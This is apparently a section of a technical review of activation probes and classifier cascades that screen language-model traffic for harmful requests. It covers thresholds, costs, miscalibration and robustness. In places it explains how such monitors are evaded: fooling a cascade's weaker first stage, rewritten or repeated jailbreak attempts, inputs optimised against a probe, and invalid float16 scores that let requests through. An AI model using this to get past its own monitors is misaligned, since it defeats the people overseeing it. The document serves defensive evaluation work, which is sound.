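Another way to test whether a probe relies on wording is to delete the most predictive words. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that this reduced AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models, and concludes that the probes mainly count keywords.

An AUROC of 0.10 means that a random harmless prompt outscores a random harmful one 90% of the time, far worse than the 0.5 that guessing gives. Removing cue words can push the AUROC below 0.5. Suppose the cue words in each harmful prompt add 5 to its logit and the rest of its text contributes −2, while each harmless prompt has a logit of −1. Removing the cue words lowers each harmful prompt's logit from +3 to −2, below that of the harmless prompts, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

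Reversing the sign of such a probe would separate the edited prompts almost perfectly, so the edited classes must still differ strongly. Either the remaining text differs, or deleting words changed the harmful prompts more than the harmless ones. The result shows that the original probe depended heavily on the deleted words, but not that the activations contain nothing else. Deleting the same number of random words from both classes would help measure the effect of the editing itself.

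*The Illusion of Intent* also proposes training probes on pairs that share vocabulary. This is contrastive training, in which the loss depends on the difference between a harmful example and its harmless partner. A common form is

loss = max(0, m − (z_harmful − z_harmless))

which is zero once the harmful prompt outscores its partner by the margin m. The paper reports a substantial improvement on same-vocabulary pairs in what it calls a preliminary pilot study. A loss of this kind wouldn't solve the threshold problem on its own. With m = 1, the pairs scoring 9 and 8 and 6 and 5 both have zero loss, although no single threshold classifies all four requests correctly. Adding the ordinary cross-entropy loss would also push the harmful and harmless scores towards opposite sides of zero.

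In Schwarz's experiments, ordinary classifiers trained on some of the 70 pairs had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the rest, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. But text-only classifiers trained in the same way reached about 0.955, so even though the pairs shared topics, they still differed in wording that a classifier could use as a shortcut. An automated check found that the topics matched in 93% of all 450 pairs, but the phrasing matched in only 72%.

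Training on broader data also helped, even with no labels from the pairs. Schwarz fitted mean-difference probes with a covariance correction on about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories. On the 70 pairs, these probes had AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 and scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in every pair, on all three models tested. These probes and a related type, with thresholds set on separate requests from the same collection, caught 87–97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13–26% of their harmless partners. On the other sets of pairs they caught only 56–91% of the harmful requests.

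This is good evidence that a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca misses some of the information about intent in the activations. The cause of the improvement is unclear because the training data, prompt format, pooling rule and fitting method all changed together. A text-only classifier trained on the same 3,000 requests would show how much of the improvement comes from wording. A probe may still rely on wording even with hard negatives in its training data, as the streaming probes' false alarms showed.

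### What to report

A tester should list the sources of the harmful and harmless examples and state which sources supplied both. The tester should also check for near-duplicates across datasets, because a held-out dataset that shares requests with the training data is not a fully independent test.

Results for each held-out dataset should include AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate, next to the same figures for a text-only classifier trained on the same examples. An average over datasets is not enough because it can hide a poor result on one of them. Fomin's average includes several harmless datasets on which the probe was almost always right, which partly hides its 43% recall on HarmBench.

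For paired prompts, the useful figures are the share of pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher than the harmless one, and the share of each class that the probe flags at the operator's intended threshold. The tester should also train a text-only classifier on some of the pairs and test it on the rest, to find out how well wording alone still predicts which prompts are harmful.

Evaluations should report false alarms separately for ordinary traffic, XSTest, OR-Bench and legitimate expert requests, with the number of prompts in each. Even with zero false alarms on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the true rate on similar prompts could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Uncertainty estimates should treat each pair of requests as one unit, because the two are not independent. The test set should also include harmful requests in plain or indirect language, because a keyword detector can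 do well on blunt requests and still miss these. Karne's probe missed more than half of the indirect requests.

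## Setting the threshold and combining the probe with a larger classifier

Once a probe passes tests like these, its operator has to choose the score at which the system acts and decide which cases a larger classifier should check.

### Why AUROC can hide poor performance

AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. A monitor that blocks requests has to work at false positive rates below 1%, but that range covers only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so a probe's true positive rate there can change its AUROC by at most 0.01.

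Suppose probe A scores every harmful request above 95% of harmless ones but below the other 5%, which are legitimate chemistry questions. Its AUROC is 0.95, yet it catches no harmful requests at any false positive rate below 5%. Probe B has the same AUROC, but its scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with equal variance. It catches 50% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate.

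In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues compare classifiers by log-space AUROC, which separates such cases. Scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1, it is

log-space AUROC = (1 / ln(b/a)) × ∫ₐᵇ [TPR(f)/f] df

where TPR(f) is the recall at false positive rate f, a is 0.001 and b is 0.1. The division by f is what makes the scale logarithmic. Probe A scores 0.15 and probe B scores 0.51. Guessing scores about 0.02 instead of 0.5, so these values aren't comparable with ordinary AUROC.

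Recall at a single false positive rate is easier to interpret than log-space AUROC, but it is noisy. With 1,000 harmless test prompts, the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate depends on the score of one prompt. Log-space AUROC reduces this noise by averaging over a range of rates, so it is useful for choosing between designs. But it also includes thresholds that the operator would never use, so the final decision should be based on recall at the intended rate, measured on a large sample.

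### How rare harm affects the flags

At a 1% false positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and their best language model only 55%. They therefore conclude that neither their probes nor most of their language models could be used alone where false positives directly affect users.

A hypothetical service shows why. Suppose it receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe with those rates screens them all. A second stage then checks the flagged requests and keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones:

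| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe alone | 43 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| Probe, then second stage | 39 | 100 | 28% |

Using the language model instead of the probe would raise the number of correct flags from 43 to 55 but leave the number of false flags at 9,999. For half of the probe's flags to be correct at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0043%.

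The second stage removes 99% of the false flags and loses only four of the correct ones. But this calculation assumes that the second stage makes few mistakes on the requests the probe flagged. These include the harmless requests that most resemble harmful ones, so the second stage may have a higher false positive rate on them than on ordinary traffic. If it kept 10% of the false flags, about 1,000 would remain.

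### Choosing the threshold

One way to set the threshold is to start from the false positive rate that users will tolerate. The operator scores a large sample of ordinary traffic and sets the threshold so that only that share of the sample scores above it. Anthropic's researchers used this method when they set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The sample has to be large because, at that rate, a sample of 10,000 conversations would have only about 10 above the threshold, and the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

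Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold τ that minimises the same weighted validation error that they use to select seeds:

loss(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives.

Such weights imply how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, and the answer depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, weighting the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts 10 times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks would mean that one missed attack is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, the same weights would mean that one missed attack is as bad as about 10,000 false alarms.

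The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. Their results for the selected probe under both weightings show how much depends on this choice:

| Error rate | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
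| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |

The higher weight roughly halved the share of short attacks that the probe missed and more than tripled its false alarms on ordinary prompts. An operator that blocks requests on the probe's score alone might prefer the lower weight. If a second stage checks the flags, the higher weight makes more sense, because most of the extra false alarms then only add some computation.

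### Three ways to route cases

A cascade needs a rule for deciding which cases go to the larger classifier. McKenzie and colleagues send the cases where the probe is least certain, which they take to be the k% with probe scores closest to the median. For these cases, they average the probe's score with the larger classifier's. Every other case keeps the probe's score. They use the median instead of 0.5 because their probes are poorly calibrated, so 0.5 may not be the point of greatest uncertainty.

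Median routing worked better in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments than sending the highest or lowest scores to the larger classifier. But their test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the classes. In ordinary traffic, where harm is rare, the median request is harmless and usually easy to classify. McKenzie and colleagues advise against median routing for deployment.

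Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model, whose decision is final.

Anthropic's cascades use one threshold and send every request the probe scores above it to the larger classifier. The probe can clear a request alone, but a refusal also requires the larger classifier's score. This suits a service where avoiding false refusals is important, although the larger classifier has to process even the most obvious attacks.

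The following table applies the three rules to four hypothetical requests. It assumes that the median score is 0.02, that k is small, and that the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.95:

| Probe score | Closest to the median | Two thresholds | One threshold |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Larger classifier | Allow | Allow |
| 0.45 | Probe decides | Larger classifier | Larger classifier |
| 0.80 | Probe decides | Larger classifier | Larger classifier |
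| 0.99 | Probe decides | Flag | Larger classifier |

Kramár and colleagues find a good pair of thresholds without trying every combination. They start by sending every example to the language model, then gradually let the probe clear the lowest-scoring examples and flag the highest-scoring ones. Both changes add some error, but the error added at one end doesn't depend on the threshold at the other. The procedure can therefore repeatedly move whichever threshold adds less error per call avoided. If clearing another 1,000 low-scoring requests would add 0.01 points of error and flagging another 1,000 high-scoring ones would add 0.05, it clears the low-scoring ones first.

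The operator may have to switch at random between two pairs of thresholds to hit an exact budget. Using the pair with the lowest error never requires random switching. Kramár and colleagues also consider fixed thresholds safer, because random decisions would give a persistent attacker several chances with the same request.

### What a cascade costs

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the average cost per request as

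C = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first stage, C₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of harmless requests that reach the second. Harmful requests are too rare to affect the total much.

The researchers compared several first stages, each followed by a classifier as large as the monitored model. One alternative to a probe was a retrained copy of the monitored model's last layer, which reuses the earlier layers' computation. On its own, this performed about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the monitored model's size. In the researchers' illustrative figures, the retrained layer uses 4.25% as much compute as running the monitored model, and the EMA probe uses 0.1%.

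If 5% of requests reach the second stage, total compute is 5.1% of what the full-size classifier would use on every request with the EMA probe as the first stage, and 9.25% with the retrained layer. Both combinations used less than a tenth of the full-size classifier's compute without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer generally did better, but the EMA probe was the best option when total compute was below 5%, because the retrained layer leaves almost none of that for the second stage.

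The formula also accounts for most of the compute saved in Anthropic's later systems. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade without a probe. Its first stage was an external classifier about a third the size of the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. On average, the cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second stage on everything, and the first stage used 77% of that. Replacing the first stage with a probe that escalates 5.5% lowers the figure to about 0.055, a drop that matches the roughly eightfold reduction they report.

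The larger classifier also adds a delay, but only for the requests that reach it.

### Why combining two detectors helps

Suppose two detectors' scores have random errors of equal variance σ², and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The error of their average has variance

σ² (1 + ρ)/2

Averaging two detectors reduces the variance by only 5% when the correlation is 0.9, but by 25% when it is 0.5. A second detector is therefore most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, even if it is no more accurate.

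When Anthropic's researchers averaged the probe's logits with those of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, the combination let through far fewer of the collected attacks than either did alone. Averaging the Haiku classifier with a smaller external classifier helped much less, although the smaller classifier takes far more computation than the probe. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's scores were.

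The improvement from averaging is better evidence that the probe adds useful information than a low correlation is, since a very noisy probe would also correlate poorly with everything. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weight for each pair on the test set, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

A cascade can outperform its second stage even without averaging. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, a low first-stage threshold sometimes gave slightly better results than the full-size classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to the first stage removing many harmless requests that the full-size classifier would have wrongly flagged, but few harmful ones that it would have caught.

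McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a language model does not always help. A fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters did worse than their probe, but the two together did better than either alone. Adding the scores of a prompted model of the same size made the probe much worse. The probe also did not improve the peak performance of their best language model, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, though the cascade came close to it with a fraction of the compute. For several other models, a cascade matched the language model's performance with a third to a half of the compute.

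### Getting past the first stage

When a cascade escalates only requests that score above a threshold, a harmful request that the first stage clears never reaches the larger classifier. If r₁ is the first stage's recall and r₂ is the second stage's recall on the cases it receives, the cascade catches r₁ × r₂ of the harmful requests. In the million-request example this is 0.43 × 0.90, or 39%, and a perfect second stage would raise it only to 43%.

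The first threshold should therefore be much lower than a threshold for blocking requests directly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false positive rate of 20–40% can be acceptable when a flag only triggers further analysis. But at that rate the larger classifier has to process at least a fifth of the traffic, which limits the reduction in its compute to a factor of five. In its cascade without a probe, Anthropic set the first-stage threshold to catch the vast majority of examples from its internal red-teaming.

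Checking whether the first threshold is low enough requires attacking the whole system, as Anthropic's red-teamers did, not just testing it on previously collected attacks. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only to make the weaker model confident that a request is harmless. If that is easier than deceiving the larger classifier, the cascade is less secure than the larger classifier alone, even if it scored higher on a fixed test set.

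### Deployment at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic ran its combined system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, meaning that the system scored conversations without acting on the result. A linear probe monitored every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For escalated exchanges, the final logit was

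z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gave an exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gave it −3, the combined score would be 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's score could outweigh a moderately high probe score. With a probe logit of 4, the combined score would be +0.85.

The system flagged 0.05% of queries. In a million queries, that is 500 flags out of about 55,000 escalations, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated. Cunningham and colleagues compare the system with three earlier ones, setting the computation of their last-generation system at 100:

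| System | Relative computation | Production queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new system's main advantage is that it uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. Its advantage in false refusals is less clear. The researchers compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for Anthropic's original classifiers, but their own implementation of the last-generation system refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the new one. A flag rate also doesn't measure how many flags were correct or how much harm the system missed.

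Google has deployed probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues describe how their findings informed that deployment, but their cascade results come from test data. A cascade of their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more cases to Flash lowered the error further at first but eventually raised it, because the probe was more reliable than Flash on the remaining cases.

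The exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The main text reports that 8% of cases are sent to Flash at the lowest-error setting, but an appendix reports about 3%. The uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap. The published curves come from trying thresholds on the test data, so their lowest points are probably somewhat optimistic. The large reduction in cost doesn't depend on these details, since even at 8% the cascade makes less than a tenth as many calls to the language model as sending it every case would.

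What counts as a false positive depends on the developer's policy as well as on the classifier. Anthropic trained safety classifiers for its later model Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. The trade publication IT Brief reported that the safeguards block ransomware and other prohibited uses, but also penetration testing and exploit development, which legitimate security teams do too. Under this policy, blocking a professional penetration tester is correct, so the classifier could have a low false positive rate and still block such users often.

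Published flag rates also cover only the traffic that the classifiers screen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters were off on platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback, so no threshold could have caught harmful requests there. The company had not treated these platforms as a source of risk, and it later raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

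### When a threshold doesn't carry over

A threshold that gives the intended false positive rate on one kind of traffic can give a very different rate on another. For example, Kramár and colleagues used short validation prompts to choose the threshold for a MultiMax probe with 20 heads. At that threshold, the probe flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts in the test set but 82.14% of harmless long prompts.

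A threshold that is too high is harder to notice than one that is too low. Anthropic's single exchange classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but it refused only 0.038% of production queries. Users would welcome the lower rate, but the threshold was higher than the company's tolerance for false refusals required, and a lower one might have caught more attacks.

McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes' scores with GPT-4o's labels and found that the match varied by dataset. It was particularly poor for mental-health messages and doctor-patient conversations, though the small size of the doctor-patient dataset may explain part of its poor match. On most datasets the probes underestimated the stakes. The language models they tested were also poorly calibrated, so replacing the probe with a larger classifier doesn't fix the miscalibration.

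An operator can check the false positive rate after deployment without labelling much data. Since nearly all requests are harmless, the share of traffic that the probe flags is close to its false positive rate, as long as that rate is well above the share of requests that are harmful. The operator should track this figure separately for short prompts, long prompts, code and each language, because the overall rate can be low even when the probe flags almost everything in one group. Recall is harder to check because it requires known harmful examples of each kind.

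### Scores that change with numerical settings

A probe's score for the same text can also change because computers round the results of arithmetic. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. It also depends on the number format, since float32 (32 bits) keeps more digits than float16 (16 bits), which keeps more than bfloat16 (also 16 bits).

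Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to detect spam, each with one batch size and number format, and tested them with others. The table shows how often a probe's verdict on the same example differed between two runs. The last two columns separate the examples by whether the model had generated the same tokens in both runs, at the positions Khatri recorded:

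| Activation read by the probe | All examples | Same tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding alone rarely changed a verdict. Most verdict changes happened because a tiny difference in the activations led the model to choose a different token, after which the two answers diverged. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size altered at least one of the first 20 tokens in 25% of examples. In float32, the same change altered no tokens and none of the 201,960 verdicts.

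When the answers differ, a different verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, because the probe is judging different text. But it causes a problem when someone tries to reproduce a flag by generating the answer again. Khatri suggests using software whose results don't depend on the batch size, or running the saved text back through the model under fixed settings before probing it.

Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy, because the gains and losses nearly cancel out. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average. Recall at a 1% false positive rate moved by at most 0.34 points. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they operate at low false positive rates on harder material. The study also covered only batch sizes of 4 to 16. An operator should therefore measure how many verdicts change at the threshold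 and batch sizes of the live service.

One model, Gemma-3-4B, failed completely in float16. Its activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold, and the three deeper layers that Khatri recorded contained only invalid values. A probe reading those layers would return an invalid score, which in standard computer arithmetic is never greater than a threshold, so a system that flags only scores above the threshold would let every request through. Anthropic's researchers found during their own development that infrastructure bugs can be effective jailbreaks, so a monitor should escalate any request without a valid score.

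## How probes hold up when people try to get past them

Some users will try to get past a probe that protects a public service. Their success depends partly on what they know about the probe and what they can observe, so a robustness result means little without a description of the attacker.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers fall roughly into three levels of access:

| Access | What the attacker has | Usual test |
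|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the probe | Attacks written for other models or other defences | Run the probe on a fixed collection of attacks |
| Repeated tries | The service's answers and refusals, but no activations or scores | Pay people to attack the running system |
| Full access | The weights of both the model and the probe | Optimise inputs against the probe itself |

A static test uses a fixed collection of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and changes the attack. A monitor can pass a static test and fail an adaptive one. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of probes and external classifiers, describes a monitor used to choose among several candidate texts. A fixed attack did at most about 6.4 percentage points of damage, but an attacker who optimised directly against the monitor's score defeated it.

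Outsiders rarely have full access to a closed commercial model, but anyone who downloads an open model and one of the probes that Ant Group released has the weights of both.

### Attacks collected beforehand

The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in Anthropic's set of about 7,000 exchanges. It stopped more attacks than the smaller of Anthropic's two external classifiers and nearly as many as the larger one, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues note that their method may understate how often attacks succeed, because it counts an attack as stopped if the probe flags it at any point, even after the user has received most of a harmful answer. They also cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result doesn't cover very long documents.

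*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* tested probes partly on attacks from an earlier campaign. The attackers in that campaign targeted Claude 3.5 models and did not know about the probes, which read a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do worse than separate classifiers when attackers target them directly, partly because a probe is built into the model being attacked.

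Google DeepMind's static test applied publicly known jailbreak methods to several hundred harmful cybersecurity requests, which produced 17,108 test prompts. None of the probes had trained on jailbreaks. A second test used 431 requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise their purpose. The table shows the share of each set that a detector missed, in per cent:

| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten requests missed |
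|---|---:|---:|
| Linear, mean | 70.48 | 47.56 |
| Linear, EMA then maximum | 2.95 | 14.15 |
| Attention | 2.40 | 43.39 |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 2.41 | 42.46 |
| Trained rolling attention, scored MultiMax | 3.58 | 22.97 |
| Trained attention, scored MultiMax | 0.8 | 3.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.74 | 20.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.64 | 33.87 |

The mean linear probe missed 70.48% of the known jailbreaks, while the selected probe missed 2.41%. Much of this gap probably comes from pooling, because the EMA probe, which differs from the mean probe only in pooling, missed 2.95%. A jailbreak usually adds text around the harmful request, which dilutes the average, as a long document does.

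The selected probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the known jailbreaks, but it missed 42.46% of the rewritten requests, about twice Flash's 20.65%. With 431 requests, sampling error is about 5 percentage points for the probe and 4 for Flash, which is too small to explain the difference. A buyer who saw only one of the two results would choose based on which one it was.

The two probes with the lowest miss rates on the rewritten requests also flagged most harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which makes them poor alternatives. The selected probe's architecture is more promising when scored with MultiMax. It missed 22.97% of the rewritten requests without flagging more of those harmless conversations, though it flagged nearly twice as many short hard negatives.

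### Why the red-teaming column understates a persistent attacker

Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten requests "adaptive red teaming", but the attacking model rewrote each request in the final set only once. In their first version, the model had up to ten turns and was told whether its earlier attempts had passed the monitor and produced a harmful answer. On 100 requests with 20 runs each, this did no better than repeating the first turn independently, so they dropped the later turns. This suggests that their automated attacker made poor use of feedback, and a skilled person might use it better.

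Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure gains from repetition. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in T tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

After the researchers improved the attacking model's instructions, a single try succeeded 26% of the time. If every request had that success rate, at least one of ten tries would succeed for 95% of requests. If half the requests had a rate of 52% and the other half could never succeed, that share would be just under 50%. The average for one try is the same in both cases, so test results should also include the share of requests that succeed at least once within a stated number of tries.

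A common error in this kind of test is to count a rewritten request as a success even when the rewriting removed its harmful purpose, in which case the monitor is right to let it through. To avoid this, the researchers counted a rewrite as a success only if it passed the monitor and produced an answer at least as harmful as the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

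The results in the red-teaming column support Kramár and colleagues' warning that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. The selected probe missed about as many rewritten requests as the plain attention probe it was meant to improve on.

### Attack types absent from training

A static test is easier when the probe has trained on the same kinds of attack. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) measured this effect. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, ran the resulting prompts on five open models, and trained probes on the last token of each prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed.

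When the training and test data contained the same methods, accuracy was at least 70% on all five models and above 80% on three. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Across the 15 combinations of model and probe type, mean accuracy on the omitted method ranged from 41% to 79%. Only Ministral-8B had a mean above 64%. Non-linear probes did not reliably transfer better than linear ones.

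Accuracy is a rough measure here because the methods differ greatly in how often they work. On Ministral-8B, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. A probe that always predicted success would therefore have high accuracy on some omitted methods and low accuracy on others. AUROC for each method would distinguish poor ranking from a badly placed threshold.

These probes also predict whether an attack succeeds, rather than whether a request is harmful. A harmfulness probe should transfer more easily, because the underlying request stays harmful however it is disguised. The selected Google DeepMind probe supports this, since it caught nearly 98% of the known jailbreaks without training on any. But good transfer is not guaranteed. The mean linear probe had a 70% miss rate, and Fomin's results on unfamiliar datasets varied just as widely.

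### Stopping attacks that would have failed anyway

Most static tests count the prompts a monitor flags, but many attacks would fail without a monitor because the model refuses. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmfulness score catches the attacks that work. They added jailbreak text to each of 100 harmful requests and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave 27 harmful answers, compared with 5 when the same requests had no jailbreak text.

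They then set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, which in practice flagged 5.7%:

| Outcome without a filter | Attacks | Stopped by the filter | Share stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack failed | 73 | 31 | 42.5% |
| Attack succeeded | 27 | 4 | 14.8% |
| All attacks | 100 | 35 | 35% |

The filter detected 35% of attacks but prevented only four of the 27 harmful answers. A randomly chosen successful attack outscored a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time. Raising the intended false positive rate to 10% increased the share stopped to 29.6% of successful attacks and 80.8% of failed ones.

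One likely reason is that the model tends to refuse the requests it represents as most harmful, so the requests that succeed tend to have lower scores. Karne's linear probe showed a similar pattern on indirect requests. Luo and colleagues' main score uses the model's attention patterns instead of residual-stream activations, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary probes. However, the reversal also appeared with several other internal scores, three target models and seven families of attack.

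The activations contained information about whether a jailbreak succeeded. A classifier trained on actual outcomes, using the same internal features, had an AUROC of 0.93 on the prompts with added jailbreak text. It still reached 0.875 when one of the five families of jailbreak text was left out of training. Kirch and colleagues found much weaker transfer, perhaps because the 35 attack methods resemble one another less than the five families do.

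### Repeated tries against a running system

The best evidence from an adaptive test with limited access comes from Anthropic's bounty programme. Participants could send prompts to the protected model through an API, and they looked for one strategy that would obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $35,000. It also gave participants sample questions and the grading criteria, which helped them judge their own progress.

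A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight at that level of detail.

The system that starts with a probe went through about 1,736 hours of attacks and 198,000 attempts. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The earlier systems went through similar programmes. In the table, the last column gives a 95% confidence range calculated from the published counts:

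| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

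The newest system has the lowest observed rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability, so it is a very uncertain estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.0001 to 0.03 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, a range that includes the last-generation system's rate of 0.019. If the new system were exactly as weak as the older one, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The range would have excluded the older rate if the programme had found only one vulnerability in about 300,000 attempts.

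The absence of a universal jailbreak is similarly weak evidence of improvement. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the last-generation system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield none about a third of the time.

These calculations treat attempts as independent, but one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, so the true uncertainty is larger. Differences between the programmes also affect the comparison. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave later participants more help, and the systems protected different Claude models.

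The programme showed that the combined system resisted a substantial, paid effort by people who could adapt to it. That is much stronger evidence of security than a low miss rate on old attacks, but it applies to the model's own refusals, the probe and the larger classifier together. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the successful attack avoided escalation or got past the second stage, so we can't use the result to estimate how robust the probe is alone.

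The rate of 0.005 per thousand also cannot be compared with the 1.4% from the static test, because the static figure counts individual harmful answers that the probe missed, while the bounty figure counts strategies that worked on at least six questions. Many single answers could get through without anyone finding such a strategy.

The results of a bounty programme also depend on who takes part. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade of two external classifiers, but expert attackers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same could be true of the system with the probe, so a finding of no universal jailbreaks should always come with a description of who looked and for how long.

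### Full access to the model and the probe

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that attackers with full access to the model made a known harmfulness probe miss most harmful cases by optimising inputs against it.

A study of layered defences gives a more detailed comparison between probes and other safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested several safeguards on two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, using 100 harmful requests. They used the requests in plain form, with one known attack reused unchanged, and in versions tailored to each safeguard. For the tailored versions, the simulated attacker knew the safeguard and could check prompts against it. The table shows the share that each safeguard blocked, in per cent:

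| Safeguard | Vicuna, plain | Vicuna, reused attack | Vicuna, tailored | Llama, plain | Llama, reused attack | Llama, tailored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Middle-layer probe | 89 | 22 | 0 | 94 | 93 | 49 |
| Early-layer probe | 21 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| External classifier, 8 billion parameters | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

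The middle-layer probe on Vicuna had an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, but it blocked none of the tailored prompts. The share of tailored prompts that produced harmful answers was 74% without any safeguard, 73% with the probe, and 3% with the external classifier.

Attackers hardly needed to tailor prompts to the probe to get past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the probe on prompts tailored to the other safeguards or to the unprotected model. It blocked only 30 of the 800 tailored prompts, 100 of which were aimed at the probe itself. Its failure on Vicuna therefore came mostly from prompts that didn't look like plain harmful requests, and only a little from deliberate evasion. A static test with more varied attacks would have revealed the weakness.

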